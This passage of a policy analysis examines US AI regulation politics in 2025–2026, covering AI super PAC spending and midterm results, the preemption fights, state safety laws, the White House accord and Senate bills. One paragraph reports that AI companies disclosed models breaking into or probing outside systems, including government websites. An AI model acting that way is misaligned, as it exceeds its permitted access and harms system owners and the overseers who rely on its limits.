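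A group's overall win rate is almost meaningless as a measure of its influence. If it supports 80 candidates who are certain to win and 20 who have an even chance, about 90 of the 100 will win even if its money has no effect. The group can raise that rate by making small donations to more candidates in safe seats.

Competitive races are more informative. The table covers those with significant AI money on at least one side, and some of the spending was in the primaries.

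| November race | Leading the Future and allies | Safety groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (R) | None reported | Andrews (D) won |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Flint (R) | None reported | Flint conceded to Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Buckhout (R) | $612,000 against Buckhout | Davis (D) won |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
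| Colorado 8th District | None reported | $600,000 against Evans (R) | Rutinel (D) won |
| Alabama 2nd District | None reported | $960,000 for Marques (R) | Figures (D) won |
| Nebraska Senate | None reported | $274,000 for Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

By this count, Leading the Future's side won one of four races and the safety groups won three of five. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that safety groups had "won big".

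These claims go too far, because the results are what one would expect in a very good year for Democrats if AI money had made no difference. Democrats won every race in the table except Nebraska's, where the main challenger was an independent. Republicans backed by Public First lost in Florida and Alabama. Republicans backed by Leading the Future lost elsewhere, and its only winner was a Democrat. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, supported Republicans for the Senate in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, and all four lost.

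The same caution applies to Tomorrow Together, a group that supports candidates who favour AI and data centre regulations. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that it won all six of its races, but this means little unless we know how many of those candidates were already ahead. Hiscott and Hendrycks, whose organisation's lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047, are careful about how much AI mattered in the wider election. They cite a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more voters named other issues, such as the cost of living.

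A better test would compare each candidate's result with a forecast made before the money arrived, or with results in similar districts where nobody spent any. Until then, the results support only the conclusion that AI money on either side was too weak to overcome the national swing.

### Did the money stop any bills?

A super PAC can lose most of its races and still succeed if legislators become afraid to write safety bills. This effect is hard to observe. When an aide advises a member to leave audits out of a draft because of what an AI group might spend, no vote or filing records that advice, and the member has good reason to give a different explanation in public.

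The likeliest example of election money affecting a safety bill is Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act, but the source who linked the rewrite to the super PAC was guessing at her motives.

There is more evidence of legislators who kept pursuing AI safety bills. In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed the strictest of the three state laws, with no votes against it in the House. By then Leading the Future had been attacking Bores for months and had spent more than $2.5 million on congressional primaries in Illinois. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the Illinois bill, which made it safer to support. Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill in Utah, won his state Senate race in June. Lasher did not abandon the subject either, although he was running in the primary where the industry was making an example of Bores.

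These cases all come from the states, and Congress may be different. House members face election every two years and have to raise money constantly, so the threat of an expensive primary is more serious. *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), a CNBC report that Rep. Lieu's office reposted, describes the donations as a bet on influencing the AI bills Congress is now writing. That bet relies on goodwill as well as fear. Leading the Future gave much of its general election money to candidates in safe seats, who didn't need it to win but will remember who helped them. They are also the members most likely to stay long enough to run committees.

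Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's super PACs after November. This seems right for Democrats in competitive seats, many of whom have just won while attacking technology companies. It is less certain for members who worry mainly about a primary, since the one legislator Leading the Future set out to defeat lost. The group's remaining $20 million would pay for two more campaigns of that size.

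## Where do AI companies and Republicans agree and clash?

Most large AI companies and most Republican leaders in Washington want a single, light national rule for AI that overrides state laws. Companies complain about having to follow different rules in different states. Republican leaders add that regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, calls blocking state AI mandates the "one consistent refrain" in the Trump administration's technology policy.

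Yet Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress in 2025 and 2026 and did not pass such a law, partly because they lacked the votes in the Senate. They held 53 of its 100 seats, and an ordinary bill needs 60 votes, so at least seven Democrats had to agree. Those Democrats would want real duties for developers in return. Republicans could avoid this by putting preemption into a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority, but then four Republican defectors could defeat it.

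Republicans also disagree among themselves. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, described lawmakers as "all over the map" on AI, even within their own parties. Some Republicans want to leave the companies alone. Others believe states should govern themselves, or distrust large technology companies over their treatment of children and conservatives.

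### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a clause to their party's main tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The House passed the bill by 215 to 214, so it would have failed if one supporter had voted no. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted against the bill if she had.

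Senate rules require each part of a budget bill to affect federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. States would in effect have had to choose between the money and their AI laws.

The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to keep the moratorium. OpenAI had already asked the White House to override state laws. Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in The New York Times that a ten-year ban was "far too blunt an instrument" because it would stop the states from acting while there was no national policy.

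Many Republican officials outside Washington also objected. Forty attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress in May, and 17 Republican governors followed in late June.

Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reconstructs the final days. On Sunday, June 29, Cruz agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, to shorten the ban to five years and exempt state laws on children's safety and on the use of artists' likenesses. Blackburn accepted the deal partly because she thought it would encourage Cruz to advance her Kids Online Safety Act.

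That night the Institute for Law & AI published an analysis showing that the exemptions might not work as Blackburn intended. The text protected such laws only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so a company could still have challenged them. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, reportedly called Blackburn's office to change her mind. Davis also claims he urged Trump not to endorse the deal.

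Late on Monday Blackburn withdrew from the deal and backed an amendment to delete the moratorium. Cruz saw that he was losing and supported the amendment too. It passed 99 to 1 on July 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against. The margin is a poor measure of opposition to the moratorium, because Cruz, its main supporter, had already given up.

Blackburn said the text could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Cruz blamed outside interests, including China and Governor Newsom, and did not mention the Republican governors. Supporters of safety laws credited groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had built the coalition against the ban.

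Transformer agreed that these groups deserved much of the credit, but called the result more a victory for critics of the technology industry than for AI safety. It thought the ban would have passed if it had covered only laws against extreme risks, such as SB 1047. Blackburn's conduct supports this view, since she first accepted a deal that would have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act for five years, then withdrew because of other laws. But a ban that narrow would also have given most technology companies much less reason to lobby for it.

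The moratorium's defeat worried some supporters of light regulation. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, feared that a populist movement hostile to the technology industry now threatened Trump's plans to build more computing capacity. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee where the moratorium began, said he would look for another way to override state laws.

### Dean Ball and the AI Action Plan

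Dean Ball, a policy analyst, spent five months in the White House in 2025 as the main staff writer of the AI Action Plan, the administration's national strategy. The plan came out three weeks after the Senate vote and still proposed using funds as leverage, advising federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend some of their money.

Ball later told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he was sceptical of regulation but worried about the technology. His main objection was that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that an early rule can commit a country to an arrangement that is hard to leave. He thought openly available AI models might one day help stop a few companies from becoming too powerful. A law that discouraged such models now could remove that option before anyone knew whether it was needed.

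Ball did not think this excused developers from their responsibility to reduce well-known dangers. He mocked the idea that holding a terrorist liable for a pandemic is enough, saying he looked forward to suing the terrorist. Supporters of SB 1047 had made much the same argument against Andreessen Horowitz.

Ball complained that companies and government worked together too little, at least in defence. The armed forces were trying to adapt consumer chatbots because cooperation with the leading developers was "insufficiently deep". Officials who hold this view will seek companies out without being lobbied, because they are short of expertise. Ball's account therefore usefully corrects the picture of an administration that simply takes orders from donors, though it also suggests how companies can become influential without asking for anything.

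Ball also argued that people who fear an AI catastrophe are "more at home on the political right" than on the left. He said many progressive critics dislike technology companies too much to believe they are about to build something so powerful. This helps explain why Bannon and some Republican senators have taken up the subject. It is less useful for predicting votes, because all three states with frontier safety laws have Democratic governors and legislatures.

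### What the December 2025 order could do

A second attempt at preemption, through the annual defence bill, failed in Congress late in 2025. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the order used two means of pressure:

- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general had to set up a team of lawyers that would do nothing but challenge state AI laws in court.
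- **Money.** States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, namely the money not needed for building networks.

The order binds federal agencies but does not cancel any state law, so developers must keep obeying a state's law until a court suspends it or the state changes it. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws or to ban states from regulating AI.

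A state may still give way to avoid the expense of a lawsuit. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, aimed mainly at discrimination. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mostly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits probably strengthened the law's opponents, but Polis had expressed doubts about it from the start and the state had already delayed it once.

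The order had less effect on laws about frontier models. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its audit requirement the following May. Each law had the support of at least some of the large developers that must obey it, which weakens the threat of a lawsuit.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement on the same subject, suggesting that federal rules already override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency had no power to override state law. A policy statement mainly announces how an agency reads the law, so a judge could disagree.

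### The March 2026 framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The recommendations had no legal force, but were meant to get Congress to pass a statute, which could do things the order couldn't.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, said in an interview reported in Bloomberg Law's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026) that Congress could pass a bipartisan bill within months. "We've gotten a very good reception from Capitol Hill," he said, adding that many Democrats also wanted a single national framework. Some did, but they wanted a different framework from his.

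By June the White House was trying to win support for preemption by combining it with new protections for children online, which many Republicans cared about more. Zweifel-Keegan reports that officials met conservative groups, including the American Principles Project and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and separately met companies that reportedly included Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. People who attended said the administration was eager to assemble a package that could pass both chambers. The administration would not say which bills it supported.

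The White House's main partner in the Senate was Blackburn, who had done more than anyone else in Congress to defeat the moratorium. She was a sensible choice, since the White House needed the Republicans who had objected in 2025. Her office said the package would include her Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which protects people's voices and likenesses. She also promised that it would not include "blanket preemption" of AI or child safety laws. But each concession to Blackburn reduced the number of state laws the package would override, and her relations with Cruz were still poor. Senate Majority Leader John Thune warned that many senators worried about "trampling" states' rights.

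Companies may also have found the trade less attractive than the moratorium. Meta and Google would have been freed from some state AI laws but would have had to accept federal duties towards children on their platforms. A developer without a large social network would have had less to lose.

### Sacks against Anthropic

Sacks's quarrel with Anthropic became public in October 2025, when he accused it on X of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

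In a statement a week later, Amodei noted that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He said Anthropic preferred a national standard but would not wait for Congress indefinitely. He also listed its work with the administration, including its Pentagon contract.

Sacks exaggerated Anthropic's role in state AI legislation. Outside advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, two New York legislators wrote the RAISE Act, and by CCIA's count state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, on subjects from hiring to deepfakes. However, Amodei has since disclosed that Anthropic prepared a draft that fed into SB 53, so the company was more involved in that law than its public endorsement suggested. Sacks himself came from venture capital, and venture capital firms were among the fiercest opponents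 of the state bills he was criticising.

Sacks repeated the charge in November 2026, when Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block risky training. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". Amodei usually answers that rules should exempt small companies not working at the frontier. This addresses the burden on start-ups, but not the more serious objection that a powerful regulator could later come to depend on the few companies it oversees.

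Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon had larger practical consequences. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found in August 2026 that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

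This dispute was about contracts, and no safety bill depended on it. It still affects how companies approach policy, because developers that sell to the government have seen what can happen to a company that disagrees with it publicly. Four days after the appeals court ruled, Amodei was at the White House to sign an agreement with Trump.

### Republicans who want stronger rules

In September 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their models had broken into or probed outside systems, including government websites. Amodei called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump dismissed the warnings as a "hoax". He also promised that his administration would not "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. The Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) contrasts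 the companies' urgent warnings with Washington's inaction.

Some Republicans agreed more with the worried companies than with their own president. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri wrote in The Washington Post that models should undergo mandatory testing before release for national security reasons. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

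Republicans in the states have gone further. Florida, which has a Republican governor and attorney general, sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, a more drastic measure than any of the three state safety laws allows. Utah's Doug Fiefia had also defied the White House over his transparency bill, and Anthropic was promoting stricter laws in Republican states, among others.

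Whether Republicans support state AI rules therefore depends partly on the office they hold. Governors and attorneys general lose power when Congress overrides state laws, whatever they think about AI. Members of Congress don't, but those planning to run for governor may see this differently. Blackburn, for example, was seeking the Republican nomination for governor of Tennessee while she negotiated with the White House.

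### The two bills blocked in September

Supporters of federal safety rules tried twice that month to pass bills in the Senate by unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass immediately unless any senator objects. Republicans objected both times.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the first bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would have made companies build an emergency shutdown for superintelligent models. He cited safety concerns, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Another Republican, Rand Paul of Kentucky, blocked the bill. In Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*, a Turkish report on the exchange, Paul says that Congress could kill innovation if it acted before people understood the technology. The conservative columnist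 Bolt (2026) agreed with him in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*.

Paul's objection to haste is reasonable for a bill that most senators had not had time to examine. But waiting until people understand the technology could delay legislation indefinitely, because even developers cannot fully explain how their models work.

The second bill came from Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, gives its name as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its main provisions:

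- An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set technical standards and security controls that the government could enforce.
- Developers of frontier models would adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release.
- They would report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

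None of the state laws gives officials access to a model before its release, so the bill was much stricter in this respect. But its ordinary deadline for reporting incidents was longer than California's 15 days.

Cruz objected on September 29. He said he shared the concern about safety but thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said that a federal law must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". The last objection seems inconsistent with the moratorium, which at least one House member had unknowingly voted for.

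Cruz was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, so he did not oppose every safety law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. If this was the text Cruz had in mind, he and Warner both accepted federal power over dangerous models. They differed over who should hold that power and what would happen to state laws. Cruz's position on the role of judges was close to that of Anthropic, which argued a few weeks later that the government should need a court's permission to block a model.

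Those talks had also stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as saying "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". Any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, and Cruz said the delay frustrated him.

### The accord of September 29

On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, company leaders met Trump at the White House. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. According to Lau and colleagues, the companies committed to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

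The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. When a reporter asked why the public should trust company leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." House Speaker Mike Johnson, who was also there, promised further deliberation but no legislation.

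The signatories interpreted the document differently. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, thanks to Trump's leadership, while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". The text was compatible with both views because, according to Roll Call, it allowed that lawmakers or regulators might eventually make the steps compulsory.

California's SB 53 could also make the accord's promises enforceable. It requires large developers to follow their own published safety plans, so a company that copied the accord's commitments into its plan would have to keep them. The administration has spent much of its effort trying to override state AI laws, even though a law like this is the most obvious way to hold companies to the agreement Trump negotiated.

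| Measure | What it does | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years | Nobody, because the Senate removed it |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Orders lawsuits against state AI laws and limits some broadband money | Federal agencies |
| Legislative framework, March 2026 | Recommends one light national standard | Nobody unless Congress acts |
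| FTC statement, July 2026 | Proposes a reading of the law that overrides some state rules | Nobody while it is a proposal |
| Accord, September 2026 | Records six companies' promises on controls and audits | Nobody, though a company could make its promises enforceable in California |

Trump signed another executive order the same day, replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in official use (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). In early October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Neither step placed safety duties on developers.

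Tillis, who had cast the only vote for the moratorium, doubted that one meeting could solve the problem. He suggested that the industry first work out what rules it could operate under, perhaps with a form of certification, and that the result could then guide state legislatures. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price.

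### What companies gained and what it cost them

Nvidia got the most concrete benefit, permission to sell AI chips to China. The Justice Department sided with xAI against Colorado's law, and the state replaced it. The department also supported OpenAI in its copyright dispute with The New York Times, according to Lau and colleagues. The companies received these benefits while they were on good terms with the White House, but not necessarily because of it, since officials may have had their own reasons in each case.

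All the leading developers also avoided binding federal safety duties, although by September some no longer wanted to avoid them. Amodei and Altman had both called for mandatory national rules but got a voluntary agreement.

Most AI companies agreed with the administration on preemption, but it was the issue on which they gained least. Trump could direct agencies and pressure governors, but only Congress could replace the state laws with a national one. While companies waited for Congress to act, New York and Illinois joined California in passing AI laws. A quieter compromise in 2025, with modest federal duties in exchange for a narrow override of state laws, might have attracted enough Democrats. The moratorium offered Democrats nothing and united child safety groups, state officials and populists against it, and these groups also opposed later attempts at preemption.

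Closeness to Trump also became a liability as the midterm elections approached. In *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, Gold (2026) wrote in early October that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. A month later Democrats won both chambers, and companies that had relied on the administration needed Democratic votes.

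Anthropic lost standing with the Pentagon and became a regular target for Trump's advisers because it kept its distance. Sacks attacked Amodei's next proposal even after the company signed the accord. But Anthropic's position on preemption has fared better than its competitors'. It opposed the moratorium and has said that federal law should override state rules only if it is at least as strict. Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that the leading House bill was moving toward that position, with new wording to preserve state laws that protect the public more.

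## Where do AI companies and Democrats agree and clash?

Democratic governors signed all three state safety laws, and Democrats wrote the bills in California and New York. But some of the industry's most useful allies have also been Democrats. Pelosi opposed SB 1047, Newsom vetoed it, and Hochul replaced most of New York's bill with California's milder text.

Part of the reason is that technology firms employ people and pay taxes in states that Democrats govern, so a governor who worries about AI also worries about losing the companies. Members of Congress face the same conflict. Maria Cantwell, the most senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, represents Washington State, home of Microsoft and Amazon. In spring 2026 she broke with her party by showing interest in the White House's plan for a light national standard, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*.

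People also move between the party and the industry. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* notes that Cheri Bustos, a former Democratic congresswoman from Illinois, was a registered lobbyist for OpenAI and Oracle before she took over a think tank. Andreessen Horowitz hired Anne Neuberger, a national security adviser in the Biden administration, as its first head of global affairs. OpenAI's policy team is full of people who used to work for Democrats.

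Donors also link AI companies and Democrats. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman gave heavily to Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign and reportedly wanted Harris to dismiss Lina Khan, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, who was enforcing antitrust law against large technology firms. That dispute was not about AI safety, but the two issues often involve the same donors and politicians.

### Chamber of Progress

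Adam Kovacevich built a trade association around these ties. He led Google's 15-person US policy team and worked for the scooter company Lime before founding Chamber of Progress in 2021. Its early members included Amazon, Google, Meta and Uber.

Kovacevich explained his reasons in Brunswick Review's early 2022 interview, *Adam Kovacevich*. He said congressional Democrats went from seeing the internet as the tool that elected Barack Obama to seeing it as the tool Russia used to elect Donald Trump, and many stopped thinking of technology as their own industry. Public interest groups on the left, he said, were under pressure to refuse company money and oppose the industry. He wanted to fill the gap with an "expressly center left" group for moderate Democrats who had some concerns but weren't "ready to throw the whole industry overboard".

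He also thought older trade associations had become timid because their members kept vetoing one another. Companies that fund Chamber of Progress have no vote or veto, and he told them to expect to be 70 percent thrilled with its work and to put up with the rest. This makes it easier for the group to take blunt positions, such as asking Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. But a company that dislikes its positions can still stop funding it, so the group isn't independent.

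Critics think Chamber of Progress's Democratic label is a disguise. Revolving Door Project's *Silicon Valley's Not-So Subtle Influence Peddler Wants Attention* (2024) calls it a business lobby with "a progressive facade" and says it aims to turn the industry's preferences into the Democratic platform. The article notes that Kovacevich once donated to the Republican Jim Jordan. It also accuses him of using Harris's defeat to blame the party's left, although her campaign had been close to the technology industry.

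The article is a polemic, and Kovacevich had already blamed its publisher for some of Biden's unpopularity. But the two sides agree on the basic facts, since he has never hidden who funds the group. They disagree about whether the group speaks for any Democrats besides its funders.

Kovacevich's evidence that it does is a theory about Democratic voters. He divides them into three kinds:

- "Latte liberals" distrust technology companies. He thinks they are at most a third of Democratic voters but dominate journalism and political staffs, including the staffs of moderate members.
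- Satisfied city-dwellers and suburbanites use delivery and ride apps all the time and have no quarrel with them.
- "Dubious dreamers" live in places like Fresno and the Bronx. They would like more technology jobs but have heard too many promises.

If he is right about the staffs, hiring former Democratic aides helps companies because so many current aides are suspicious of the companies. But he was describing attitudes to shopping and delivery services, and someone who likes those may still object to a data centre nearby. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that by June 2026 only 26 percent of Americans supported building AI data centres, the lowest share among 15 large economies.

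Kovacevich also described the kind of regulation he would like to see, citing the three-hour limit the government adopted after passengers sat for hours in grounded planes. He guessed that the limit had 90 percent support and said he did not know what the equivalent for technology would be. The RAISE Act was nearly as popular, yet his group opposed it. He might answer with a point he made in the same interview, that support falls once people hear what a law would do to the products they use. That is a fair warning about polls, but it applies weakly to a law that makes a few developers write safety plans and report accidents.

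### Three Democratic positions

Some Democrats prefer to work with the industry. Kovacevich has presented Representative Ritchie Torres of New York as a model for the party. In February 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado joined Cantwell and two Republicans in reintroducing a bill that would have CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, develop standards and promote partnerships with companies and universities. The Office of Sen. John Hickenlooper (2026) described the goal as "responsible innovation".

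A second group wants binding safety rules. Alex Bores published an eight-point federal plan in February 2026, during his campaign for Congress. It would have applied the original RAISE Act nationally, including its independent safety tests. It also called for talks with China and preparations for an emergency shutdown. Representatives Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia have since worked on federal safety bills.

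The populists want to slow the industry down and share out its profits. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal ban on building data centres. The ban would last until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", spread its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity prices. In June, Sanders announced a second bill that would give the government half of the shares in large AI companies. Ocasio-Cortez also urged Democrats to refuse the industry's donations.

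The second and third groups agree that the companies have too much freedom, but their remedies differ. A safety law lets a developer build as many data centres as it likes if it tests its models and reports what goes wrong. A construction ban slows every developer, however careful, and doesn't require tests of the models they already have. It could also push development to countries with weaker rules. The Sanders bill tries to prevent this with broad export controls, which Transformer called "at best a stopgap".

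Their reasons differ too. Sanders spoke at length about human extinction when he announced the ban, while Ocasio-Cortez talked about immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs. The policy analyst Anton Leicht expects environmental and labour groups to win most disputes inside such a coalition because they have more members and bigger lobbies. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, has accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development". Some of those groups do take money from people who work at AI companies, and many of the people they want to regulate are former colleagues.

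The division is only partial. Bores co-sponsored a one-year moratorium on data centres that New York's legislature passed in 2026. In San Francisco, the left-wing candidate Saikat Chakrabarti publicly asked why Anthropic had released a new model despite its own concerns. Dean Ball read this as an attempt by Chakrabarti to position himself to the left of Scott Wiener on safety.

Unions do not fully side with the populists either. They object to AI that replaces workers, but data centres provide construction jobs, and unions helped defeat bills to restrict the centres in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania. A Democrat who supports a ban on building data centres therefore risks losing allies who would support most other limits on the industry.

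The proposal for public ownership has some unexpected support. Sam Altman reportedly suggested to Trump that OpenAI voluntarily give the government some shares, and Trump said the public could become "a partner", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Sanders wants the government to use its votes on company boards to block harmful decisions. But the proposal would also give the public half of the industry's profits, and a government that relied on that money for Medicare or education might hesitate to hold back a profitable model.

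### The June draft

These differences became public on June 4, 2026, when Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft offered each side something it had failed to get alone. Safety advocates would get federal requirements for the largest developers, and the industry would get a three-year break from state laws on AI development.

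The safety part was stronger than any existing state law in one respect. Large developers would have to hire a licensed outside auditor. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the audits would be twice a year. Unlike an auditor in Illinois, this one would also judge whether the developer's safety plan was good enough to prevent a catastrophe and, if it wasn't, say what the company should do instead. CAISI would license the auditors and receive $100 million a year.

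The draft did not require companies to follow an auditor's advice. An aide to Trahan told Transformer that the version she introduced would. That requirement would have given auditors more power over developers than any American official has. The aide's remark shows what Trahan's office wanted in June, but a Republican co-sponsor might not accept it.

In exchange, the bill included a clause against state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could still regulate deployment, meaning how people and businesses use AI. The sponsors presented this as a narrow clause about frontier safety. Critics feared it would also block child safety laws without replacing them, because a state law on how companies train chatbots for children regulates development too.

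People who had read the draft disagreed even about whether it would override existing state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override laws such as the one Illinois had just passed. In the same article, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that the draft traded away "existing and future" protections and that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

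### Who rejected it

The House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft bill the day it came out, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Ted Lieu of California, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey lead the commission. Aides to Lieu and Foushee had just been on the industry-funded trip to Austin, but it evidently did not win their bosses' support for the bill.

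Lieu told Roll Call that the commission spoke only for itself. He shared Trahan's sense of urgency but thought she had skipped a step, because "you have to build a consensus" before a bill can pass. The commission planned to give Hakeem Jeffries its own framework by the end of the year, for use if Democrats won the House. Transformer's explanation was less flattering: Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterms. Democrats could have had both motives, and because they expected to win a majority in five months, they had good reason to wait for better terms.

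The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and the ACLU, a civil liberties group, opposed the override of state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group that had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, also opposed it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was polite about the attempt but wanted states to "continue to lead". The states had passed three safety laws, while Congress had passed none.

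Not all safety advocates agreed. The Institute for Law & AI, whose analysis had helped sink the moratorium, wrote that Congress should not pass the draft as it stood. But it called a similar bill, with a narrower override and stronger federal powers, "an excellent first step". It noted that Obernolte had supported the moratorium, which would have replaced state laws with almost nothing, and was now accepting serious duties for developers. Leicht went further and thought the exchange worthwhile, because the federal government would start building the expertise it needed, and waiting for a Democratic Congress would use up time the country might not have.

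In its own blueprint, published that week, OpenAI accepted mandatory federal evaluations of the most capable models but said the agency should not be able to "approve or block deployments". The company therefore had less reason to like the audits if developers would have to obey them, as Trahan's aide had said.

Republican leaders were not enthusiastic either. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee, not Obernolte, for an AI bill. Some senior Republicans thought the override was too narrow. But Republicans in the states had objections like the Democrats'. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, had argued against the White House's earlier plan, saying states needed to keep their power to pass AI laws.

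In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) argued that overriding state AI laws would take a bipartisan compromise. The draft was such a compromise, but it still lacked a majority in either party.

### The July bill and the November revision

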